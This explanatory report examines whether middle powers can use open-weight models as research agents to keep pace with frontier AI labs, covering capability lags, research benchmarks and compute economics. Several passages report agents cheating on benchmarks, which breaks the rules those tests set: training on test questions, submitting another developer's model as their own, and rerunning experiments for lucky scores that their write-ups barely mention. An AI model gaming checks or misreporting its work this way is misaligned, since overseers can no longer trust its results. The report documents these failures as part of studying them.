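# Open research-automating AI models and whether middle powers can catch up

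## What would it mean for a middle power to catch up with open models?

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models come from a few companies in the United States and China. Other countries use them as customers, on terms that the companies and their governments set. Some developers, most of them Chinese, also publish models that anyone can download, and the best of these are some months behind the leaders. Downloadable models can now do part of AI research. Countries such as France, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, which have no leading developer of their own, might therefore use them as a research workforce and stay closer to the leaders than their budgets and pools of researchers would otherwise allow.

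### Open models, closed models and the frontier

A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a neural network, which is a very large set of connected computing units. Each connection has a number that sets its strength, and these numbers are called the model's weights, or parameters. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's answers. Anyone who has the file of weights and enough chips can run the model.

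The developer of a closed model keeps the model's weights, and outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service or a licensed host. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, though its developer usually doesn't release the training data or full details of how it was trained. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that users can host such a model privately without sending data back to the provider, and that the provider cannot change or withdraw their copy. Users of closed models have no such assurance. In June 2026, a US government order cut foreign users off from the two most advanced models of the American company Anthropic.

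Worries of this kind feed the interest in sovereign AI, a state's effort to control some of the chips, data, models or services it needs to use AI. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four routes to more control: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with one of the two AI superpowers, sharing sovereignty with other countries, or hedging across suppliers. None of these would make a state independent, because even the United States and China rely on chokepoints, parts of the supply chain that few suppliers control and others cannot quickly replace. One example is the machines made by the Dutch company ASML that print the patterns on advanced chips. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, separate training sovereignty, the ability to train leading models at home, from inference sovereignty, the ability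 to run capable models on infrastructure that the state controls. They think states that start with little can afford inference sovereignty but that training sovereignty is out of their reach.

The frontier means the most capable models that exist at a given time. It matters whether this includes models that nobody outside the company that built them has seen. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI*, based on an expert workshop, that leading companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. A state that matched the best model on sale would then still be behind the models those companies use internally.

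There are two ways to measure the distance to the frontier. One is the lag, the time between a closed model reaching some score and an open-weight model reaching the same score. The lag changes over time. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that in early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model comparable with a closed one from OpenAI, that OpenAI and Anthropic pulled well ahead within months, and that a DeepSeek update then brought it close again. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) uses a second measure, the "frontier premium", which is how much better the best system is than the best open or cheap alternative. A six-month lag can come with a small premium if the older model is good enough, or a large one if only the newest model can do something that everyone wants.

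### Which states count as middle powers

In the AI debate, a middle power is roughly a state with real economic and institutional weight that hosts no developer of the most capable models, but definitions vary. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, first used the term narrowly, in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, for most advanced economies other than the United States and China. *The Race Worth Winning*, which he wrote with Dean Ball for the Foundation for American Innovation, instead defines middle powers as countries that have institutional and industrial capacity but cannot develop frontier AI. Chatham House counts countries that cannot compete with the United States and China but still aim to influence how the world develops, uses and governs AI.

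Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, object that a definition by wealth leaves out countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding rules for model providers. They instead define middle powers by their position in the AI economy. Their numerical test is that no developer headquartered in the country has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold a Californian law sets for frontier models. France and Canada are their boundary cases. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put both companies below the threshold. A lower threshold could move France out of the category. Britain is hard to classify for another reason, since Google DeepMind began in London but belongs to an American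 company.

### How developers make a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. They then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad general knowledge but is not yet a useful assistant.

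Post-training teaches a pre-trained model to behave as its developers want, or adapts it to a particular purpose. Developers show the model examples of the behaviour they want and use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when it does a task well. A program can often check results in mathematics and code, so the model can practise these tasks at scale. Post-training needs less computing power than pre-training but more human labour. Developers then add tools, safety filters and software that turns the model into an agent, able to plan and act over many steps. They deploy the system and keep updating it. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

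Nobody knows in advance which mixture of data or which training method will work best, so researchers train and test many models to find out. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that AI companies use most of their computing budget for these experiments. Even the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which can copy some of what the leaders have found, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

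A country needs chips for two purposes that are easy to confuse. Experiment compute is the computing power researchers use to train and test models, while inference compute is the computing power needed to run a finished model. The largest open-weight models need a lot of inference compute. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips working together. An AI agent that does research uses inference compute to think and then experiment compute to test its ideas.

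Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a partial shortcut to catching up. It transfers some of the stronger model's abilities at a fraction of the original cost. Because it requires a stronger model to learn from, it cannot by itself advance the frontier.

### What research agents can take over

Research automation means using AI agents to do AI research, from choosing and coding experiments to reading the results. Toner and colleagues divide that work into two jobs. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs and assemble datasets. Research scientists propose hypotheses, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas get scarce chips. At the time of the July 2025 workshop, AI helped mainly with the engineering. One participant from a leading company had used internal tools to generate about a thousand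 practice environments for reinforcement learning, far more than he could have made himself.

Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The company said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its target for March 2028 is still a system that sets its own research questions. Agents have already done some of the scientist's half of the job. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that proposed ideas, ran experiments and iterated on one open problem, how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The agents outperformed human researchers, but on a single problem with a clear target, which is the kind of work that suits agents best.

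Post-training looks like the easiest stage to automate. A test called PostTrainBench measures how much an AI system can improve an open-weight model. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 468* in August that Locus, a research system from the startup Intology, had scored 44.7%, ahead of the other agents, and that it passed the human baseline when given a huge amount of computing power. In data work, developers already use models on a massive scale to filter training text and grade answers. Agents can also write and debug the code for a pre-training run, but the run still needs a very large number of chips, which agents can reduce only by discovering more efficient methods.

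### Three things "catching up" can mean

The most ambitious goal is to match the best model. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in July 2026, Leicht guessed that a coalition of allied states would need about $500 billion over four years to do this, and said he did not expect it to happen. Open models could help the engineers of such a project, but a state that only downloads and improves them starts with a model that is already behind the best one.

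A second goal is to stay a steady number of months behind the leaders. People call this being a "fast follower", and Leicht notes that the phrase covers two different plans. A state could build its own models independently and do it slightly worse, in which case it pays almost as much as the leaders and never has the best product. Or it could watch what the leaders release, work out how they did it and distil what it can. This is far cheaper, but it works only as long as the state can see what the leaders are doing. Epoch AI observes that even a follower who understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for the training run, while the leaders moved on.

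The third goal is for a country to control models that are good enough for a ministry, a hospital or a power grid, even if the leaders have better ones. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic infrastructure for running such models would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting an open model to a national language would cost single-digit millions. Ukraine has chosen this approach, basing its national language model on Google's open-weight Gemma. A Ukrainian contributor to a Tony Blair Institute report explains that "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer". Such a model also gives a state an outside option, something to fall back on if negotiations fail. Writing about cyber defence, Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a trailing capability is "a floor, not parity".

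A case from business shows how much this third goal can achieve. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of at most three dozen people at the information company Thomson Reuters spent three months improving an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using no more than 368 advanced chips. The final training run cost under $450,000 and the whole effort about $40 million. On the team's own set of tests, many of them legal, the model's average score rose from 73.0 to 78.5, just short of the 79.5 scored by Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model from Anthropic. But its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9, compared with 66.8 for Kimi K3. A small team can evidently bring an open model close to good closed ones on the tasks it cares about. But research agents depend on coding more than on any other skill, so the result is little evidence of whether the improved model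 could carry the research forward. The team also depended on others for its base model and chips.

Which goal middle powers should pursue depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and his co-authors sort the possibilities by the speed of progress and the size of the frontier premium. If the premium stays small, models behind the frontier will be good enough. If it is large and progress is fast, access to the frontier is what matters. Leicht and Ball (2026) would rather set catching up aside, because they think the race middle powers can win is adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

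### The hopeful argument and its premises

The hope that open models will let a middle power keep up rests on five premises, and sceptics have an answer to each.

1. Open models can do useful AI research. A good deal of that research is engineering, which agents already do well. Sceptics reply that the rest takes judgment, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research* records agents that misjudged what was worth publishing, met setbacks without imagination and backed out of dead ends badly.

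2. Research labour is what these states lack. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, by Epoch AI's reckoning, and few treasuries can hire at that price. But the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* expect that the computing power for experiments would hold progress back even if research labour became abundant.

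3. They have enough chips to use that labour. The Thomson team managed with a few hundred, and Forethought's interviewees also think that AI labour could draw many more insights out of limited computing power, for example through smaller experiments. Against this, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and a state with few chips must divide them between running the agents and running the experiments that the agents propose.

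4. Capable open models will keep coming. They have followed the frontier at a fairly constant distance so far, and nobody can recall weights that a state has already downloaded. Yet each release is a company's choice, which the company or its government can reverse.

5. A lag of a few months is tolerable. If a new material takes two years to go from discovery to factory, it hardly matters who discovered it in March and who in July. Leicht's worry is that faster research and more automated production would let the leader turn each head start into the next, so that a constant lag in months became a growing gap in power.

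How many of the five premises a state needs depends on its goal. A state that wants models good enough for its own use can do without the first two and have human engineers adapt the models it has already downloaded. To keep a steady lag behind the leaders, it needs all five to hold every year. To match the best model, it would also need research agents to help it more than they help the leaders. Epoch AI argues that, in general, if an efficiency gain benefits both sides equally, a tenfold gap in computing power stays tenfold. The leaders can download open models too, and they have better models of their own and more chips to run them on. Epoch AI expects that these advantages could widen the gap in capability within a few years even if the gap in computing power stayed the same, which would put the steady lag in doubt as well.

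## How well can openly available models do AI research?

Few people have directly tested how well open models do AI research. Many more have measured general ability, and most of their estimates put the best open models three to seven months behind the best closed ones.

### The lag on general tests

For each major open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model matched its score and the release of its weights. The scores come from the Progress Index, which the model-testing company Artificial Analysis uses to put old and new models on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. The leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days before Kimi's weights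 were released. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, and Claude Fable 5 had reached that score 177 days before Ergo's weights were released. A government that ruled out Chinese models would therefore have been about three months further behind.

A lag measured this way grows every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. It is fairer to compare models by their lag on release day, which Raschka gives as 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon Ergo. There is no clear trend in these lags, and four models are too few to expect one.

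Epoch AI gets similar results with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag for open models of around three months in October 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, or eight points on the index, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag is longer for some skills. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open models trailed by about seven months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a similar lag in hacking ability. Hacking differs from AI research, but both require an agent to work alone for a long time, write code, notice when something has failed and try another approach.

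In July 2026 AISI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, with the longer figure for tasks that take many steps. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's newer *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models at breaking into three simulated computer networks. Kimi did about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model from June, and neither completed the hardest network. Kimi's weights came out in November, so the lag was about five months.

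Another Chinese model, GLM-5.3 from Zhipu AI (known outside China as Z.ai), shows that an open model can improve without a new base model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and judged that it was probably the most capable open model on cyber tasks at its release but still significantly behind the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.3 followed in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete working attacks on its own, an ability Anthropic had first announced for Claude Mythos Preview five months before their article. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but Epoch AI also got GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each.

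noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Zhipu's account of where the improvement came from: "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3". If that is right, a developer can gain a good deal from an existing base model. That is encouraging for middle powers, because post-training is the stage they could most easily take on themselves. It doesn't follow that they could do it as well as Zhipu or as cheaply.

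### What the public comparisons miss

These lags all compare open models with closed models that outsiders could test. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Claude Mythos Preview is a partial example, because Anthropic announced it in spring 2026 but gave access only to selected defenders of critical software. Comparisons of publicly available models therefore leave it out.

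The omission matters here because the leading companies use their unreleased models for research. Open developers also hold models back. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights only in November. But a state that depends on downloads can't use Moonshot's private models either, so the published lag is best read as the minimum by which such a state will be behind.

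Public tests may also understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post, compares results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions model developers haven't seen. It concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show, possibly because developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to widely used tests. If the same factor applied to Epoch AI's four months, the true lag would be closer to eight. However, the post notes that people with private tests often run Chinese models through other companies' servers to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured server can make a model look worse than it is.

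### A race to train a small model

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published by Elie Bakouch and the company Prime Intellect in August 2026, compares how well open and closed models do AI research. It covers 153 runs by 18 models on the "nanoGPT speedrun", a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. The small model has 124 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models have. In this version, the score is the number of training steps, or rounds of adjusting the weights, that the small model needs to bring its prediction error on unseen text down to 3.28, so lower scores are better.

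Each research agent started with a training script that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry needed 2,600. The agent had information that a better method existed but no internet access, so it had to rely on experiments and what it had learned in its own training. Most of the useful changes were to the optimizer, the rule for updating a model's weights based on its errors at each step. Each agent had exclusive use of eight Nvidia H200 chips, and the longest reported run took 8.7 days.

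Real improvements are hard to tell from luck because training the small model twice with the same recipe but different random starting points gives slightly different final errors. A change that does nothing can therefore look like an improvement in a single run. Prime Intellect accepted a new record only if the agent trained its recipe eight times, on starting points it couldn't choose, and the average error was below 3.27859. A recipe whose true average error was exactly 3.28 would pass that test by luck about once in a thousand attempts.

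The table shows selected results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. The starting script takes 3,290 steps, and the human record is 2,600. Each model's score is the share of that 690-step difference it removed. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, so it removed 564 of the 690 and scored 81.7%.

| Model and agent software | Weights | Steps after 24 hours | Best result in steps | Share of gap closed | Length of run in days |
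|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | Closed | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | Closed | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3, Prime Agent | Open | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | Open | 3,135 | 2,974 | 45.8% | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | Closed | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | Closed | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
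| GLM 5.2, Pi | Open | 3,200 | 3,150 | 20.3% | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Code | Open | 3,205 | 3,205 | 12.3% | 1.1 |

Kimi K3, which anyone can download, finished ahead of two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, and almost level with Claude Opus 5. Using the same Kimi Code software, Kimi K3 closed 45.8% of the gap, while an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7, closed only 7.2%. The other open models, including GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did much worse than Kimi K3, so "open models" is too broad a category for a state to plan around.

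The order in the table is less certain than it looks. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model, compared them after about a day and continued only the most promising, so the results show each model near its best. The runs also differed in length. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.3 were still running when the results came out, and GLM 5.3 had not yet set any record.

After 24 hours, when the models can be compared on equal time, Kimi K3 with Prime Agent had reached 3,125 steps, 115 behind Fable 5. Two runs of the same model with the same software typically differ by about 54 steps at that point, so Fable 5's lead is probably real, but Kimi K3's 35-step lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be luck. The final 44-step difference between Kimi K3's two entries could easily be luck too, so it is hard to attribute the better result to the agent software.

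The models mostly had the same ideas but differed in how they ran and interpreted their experiments. Weaker models dropped a whole family of related ideas after one bad result. Some mistook their own programming errors for evidence, and Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique this way. The stronger models repeated borderline experiments on three starting points and ran all eight only when success looked likely. They also retried failed ideas after changing the recipe, since a change that did nothing before might help now. Kimi K3 did some of this. It removed two of its earlier improvements after a new technique made them useless.

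Prime Intellect also deliberately gave the agents instructions with a slightly too large estimate of the random variation. The agent measured the variation itself in 62 of roughly 100 runs, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the table. Running more experiments was no substitute for this care. GPT-5.6 Sol ran 963 experiments in its best run and Claude Opus 5 ran only 292, yet Opus 5 closed far more of the gap.

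In one run, Kimi K3 worked much as a competent junior researcher would. The optimizer relies on a short formula with three coefficients. Kimi K3 wrote a small simulation of the formula, fixed an error in its first attempt and found coefficients that made the mathematics look much cleaner. When it trained the small model with them, the final error was slightly higher than with the standard coefficients (3.28895 against 3.28684), and Kimi K3 revised its hypothesis.

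No run produced a fundamentally new method. The winning recipes combined techniques that closely resemble published ones. Bakouch can't tell whether the lack of new methods comes from the contest, which rewards many small gains, or from a limit in the models. Prime Intellect has commercial interests in the subject, since it sells computing power and built Prime Agent, the software used for Kimi K3's best result. But the company has published the records of the runs, so others can check them.

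It is also unclear how far success in this contest carries over to large models, because a trick that saves training steps on a model with 124 million parameters may do nothing for one a thousand times larger. Prime Intellect doesn't claim otherwise. The study is good evidence that Kimi K3 can run a long series of experiments without help, but weaker evidence that the results would be useful. The study didn't include Kimi K3.1 Pro or Amazon Ergo because they came out later.

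### Turning a base model into a useful one

The speedrun tests research on pre-training, while *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests research on post-training. Each agent received a small base model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on a single H100 chip. To improve the model's score, the agent had to find training data and write the code from scratch. The benchmark used four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven tests covering mathematics, coding, science, medical advice, creative writing and the use of software tools.

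In the first results, from March 2026, the best agent was Claude Opus 4.6 with an average of 23.2%. The versions of the same small models that their own developers had post-trained scored 51.1%, and the untrained base models 7.5%. The open models were well behind:

- GLM 5 scored 13.9%, Kimi K2.5 10.3% and MiniMax M2.5 9.5%.
- GLM 4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking, both from an older generation, scored 7.5% and 7.2%, so on average their ten hours of work achieved nothing.

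Even 13.9% is less impressive than it sounds. Base models often fail these tests because they put the answer in the wrong format, and Rank and colleagues expect an agent to reach about 30% mostly by teaching the models to follow instructions. Without any training, the base models scored 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples, which was higher than the score of any open agent in the study at that time.

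The comparison was a little unfair to the open models. They ran once each in a general-purpose agent program called OpenCode, while most of the leading closed models ran three times in software built by their own developers. The choice of software can change scores a lot. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own program and 7.7% in OpenCode. But the software made almost no difference for Claude Opus 4.5, so it is unclear how much the open models lost by running in OpenCode.

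Agents did much better when the target was narrow. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's small Gemma model to 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, compared with 67% for the version Google post-trained. Google wanted a model that was good at many things, whereas the agent could sacrifice other abilities to raise one score, so the result is limited evidence that agents could replace a post-training team. But a ministry that needs a model for one well-defined job may accept that sacrifice, provided it can write a test that accurately measures how well the model does the job.

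Agents also cheated. The rules forbade training on the test questions or handing in a different model, and another AI model checked each run. In one round of checks, it flagged misconduct 23 times across five agents. Twelve of those flags came from 84 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer. Open models cheated too. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science test and repeated them ten times in its training data, and it wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Kimi K2.5, after several failed attempts at training, submitted a finished model from Alibaba as its own work. When the checker caught an agent, the run got the untrained model's score, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the checker can miss cheating or flag runs that followed the rules.

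This unreliability is a problem for a national laboratory because, if agents produce results faster than people can verify them, much of the saved labour goes into checking. A state short of researchers is probably also short of people who can do that checking.

Scores have risen since March, with Intology's Locus reaching 44.7%, but later scores aren't necessarily comparable with March's 23.2%. Rank and colleagues planned harder versions of the test that would add new target tests once models master the old ones and give agents newer base models to train, so a percentage from one of those versions would measure something different. Even if the tests stay the same, the agent's software and computing budget may change. Locus, for example, was built for research, while the March results came from general coding agents.

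Much of the recent work has gone into that surrounding software. *TrainExplorer* (2026) kept the original tests, base models and time limit. It compared several specialised post-training systems run on the open GLM-5.2, and its general coding agents included Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes one such system that organises an agent's attempts at building a dataset into a tree and saves the lessons from them, and another that makes the agent follow explicit steps for planning, training and evaluation. RSI-Dojo itself generates large numbers of post-training practice tasks, so that developers can train the skill into a model instead of relying on surrounding software to supply it. Anyone who has a model's weights can attempt this, so a country could in principle make a model it has downloaded better at research.

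### Can the models invent anything?

The speedrun and PostTrainBench give the agent a number to improve, as did the study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which agents outperformed human researchers. Much of AI research has no such number at the start, because someone first has to come up with a method worth testing.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, Epoch AI's attempt to test this. The test takes a recent discovery by human researchers and checks whether models whose training ended before it was published can discover something as good. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to invent a new technique that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 chip-hours, 300 times as many as in a PostTrainBench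 run, and no internet access.

Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its method also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results after equal training time and excluded gains from breaking the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15%, and even that gain seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

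Both models made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. Fable 5 described this in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them at all. The best agents handled the same problem of noise well in the speedrun, but Prime Intellect had fixed the starting points and required eight runs. Those rules, which most research lacks, left little room to pick out lucky runs.

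The models were short of ideas, but they also struggled to implement a published method. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was finishing the work, and both showed signs of having memorised details of SDPO. GPT-6 Astra used a partial copy of the technique and got the highest score, though it was still below the original paper's. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short, although Epoch AI had given it the text of the paper. A country whose agents can read every published paper would still need people who can make the published methods work.

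These four models are all closed, so InnovationEval has not directly measured an open one. It would be surprising if Kimi K3 succeeded where Fable 5 failed, given how far behind it finished in the speedrun. But InnovationEval has so far covered only one discovery, and newer models have appeared since. Owen and Bye stress that progress has been very fast and that models would have done far worse a year earlier.

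*MLS-Bench* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a broader test with similar results, sets agents 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, the agent must improve one part of a system and show that the improvement still works in other settings and at larger scale, which catches tricks that work only on the original test. As of May 2026, agents were far from reliably beating methods designed by people, and they tuned existing methods more easily than they invented new ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to planning and validation, which fits what Owen and Bye saw when models already had the answer.

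On this evidence, the best open models can do a good deal of engineering and tuning when someone sets a clear target and checks the results. In these tests, neither open nor closed models managed to discover new training methods independently. A middle power can therefore use open models to multiply its researchers' work, but it still needs those researchers to choose the problems and catch false results.

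How much AI models speed up research work depends on how recent they are. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, describes a pilot study in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Opus 4.6 led PostTrainBench in March and Fable 5 was out by June, so the models are only months apart. One task in a pilot isn't enough to establish the size of the effect, and both models are closed. But if the difference is typical, a national laboratory whose model is a few months behind could have a useful assistant and still take almost twice as long as its competitors to do the same engineering.

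## How far does automated research make up for a shortage of chips?

Research output depends on labour, which people or agents can supply, and on the compute needed to test ideas. An open model gives a country with few researchers more labour but no more chips, and running the agents uses chips that could otherwise run experiments.

### A formula for research output

Economists use production functions to describe how inputs combine into output. Most of the debate about automated research uses one with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

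Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is research output, meaning here the speed at which a laboratory improves its algorithms. K is experiment compute, and L is human and AI labour combined. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing, a laboratory that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. The exponent ρ is a convenient way of writing σ. When σ is 1, ρ is zero and the formula becomes Y = K^α × L^(1 − α).

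How far extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips depends largely on whether σ is above or below 1. Below 1, compute and labour are complements, and adding labour while compute stays fixed only brings output closer to a ceiling. At 1 or above, there is no ceiling. Above 1, a laboratory could even get some results without running experiments.

With equal weights (α = 0.5) and an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to Y = 2KL/(K + L). A follower with 1 unit of compute and 0.1 units of labour produces about 0.18. A leader with 10 units of each produces 10. With ten times the compute and a hundred times the labour, the leader produces 55 times as much as the follower.

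Suppose that research agents give the leader and the follower 1,000 units of labour each. The follower's output rises elevenfold, to 2.0, while the leader's only doubles, to 19.8. The ratio between their outputs falls from 55 to about 10, which is the ratio of their compute, so the remaining gap comes from chips rather than talent. Adding more agents would barely help the follower, because at this elasticity one unit of compute can never yield more than 2 units of output.

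The follower does much better if labour can replace compute more easily. The table repeats the example at four elasticities.

| Elasticity | Follower's output before agents | Follower's output with agents | Follower's gain | Leader's output ÷ follower's, before | Leader's output ÷ follower's, with agents |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 2.0 | 11 times | 55 | 9.9 |
| 0.83 | 0.28 | 10.4 | 38 times | 36 | 5.7 |
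| 1 | 0.32 | 31.6 | 100 times | 32 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 266 | 614 times | 23 | 1.1 |

At an elasticity of 2, the follower ends up only 12% behind a leader with ten times its compute. If that were the true value, open models would nearly make up for the follower's shortage of chips.

But the example understates the leader's advantage, because it assumes that both sides have the same amount of labour. Agents run on chips, so a leader with ten times the chips can run ten times as many agents. In this formula, a laboratory with ten times as much of both inputs produces ten times as much, so the follower would stay a factor of ten behind however easily labour could replace compute. This still assumes that both sides use equally good models, although the leader can use its own unreleased ones.

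The follower also has to divide its chips between agents and experiments. Suppose it has one unit of chips, which would provide 100 units of labour if used only to run agents. At an elasticity of 0.5, the follower does best to run agents on about 9% of its chips and experiments on the rest, for an output of 1.65. If the open model then needed half as many chips to do the same work, output would rise only to 1.74. Such a saving matters more when agents need more chips to begin with. If the unit of chips provided just 1 unit of labour, an equal split would be best, and halving the chips needed for the same labour would raise output by 37%.

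### Tasks that only people can do

The formula treats all labour as alike, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

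Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. The tasks are complements, so the ones agents can't do limit total output. With his central value of 0.61 for the elasticity between tasks, if agents could do half the tasks, an unlimited supply of them would raise a laboratory's research capacity only about sixfold. This ceiling is proportional to the number of human researchers, so a country with a hundredth of the leader's researchers would have a ceiling a hundredth as high. Automation therefore closes the talent gap only when agents can do nearly all the work. They probably can't yet, since even the best closed models in Epoch AI's test failed to invent a training method as good as the one people had found.

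More capable agents aren't enough either if there are few chips to run them on. If a country's chips can run agents equal in output to its human research staff, it can at most double its research capacity in Tadepalli's model. It reaches that limit once the agents can do half of the tasks. Learning to do more tasks doesn't help, because the same chips then have to cover all of them. To get further, the country needs more chips or an AI model that does more work per chip. Tadepalli leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so a shortage of experiments would add to these limits.

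### Estimates of the elasticity

Nobody knows how easily labour can replace experiment compute in AI research. The best-known attempt to measure this is Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected data on staff, pay, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, then labour and compute must be easy to substitute for each other. This method gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. If that estimate is right, a follower with plenty of AI agents could use them to compensate for a shortage of chips.

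Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could afford to run at close to the size of its full training runs. They did this because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about leading models as those models grow. Such experiments have become more expensive over time, even though computing has become cheaper. With this measure, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

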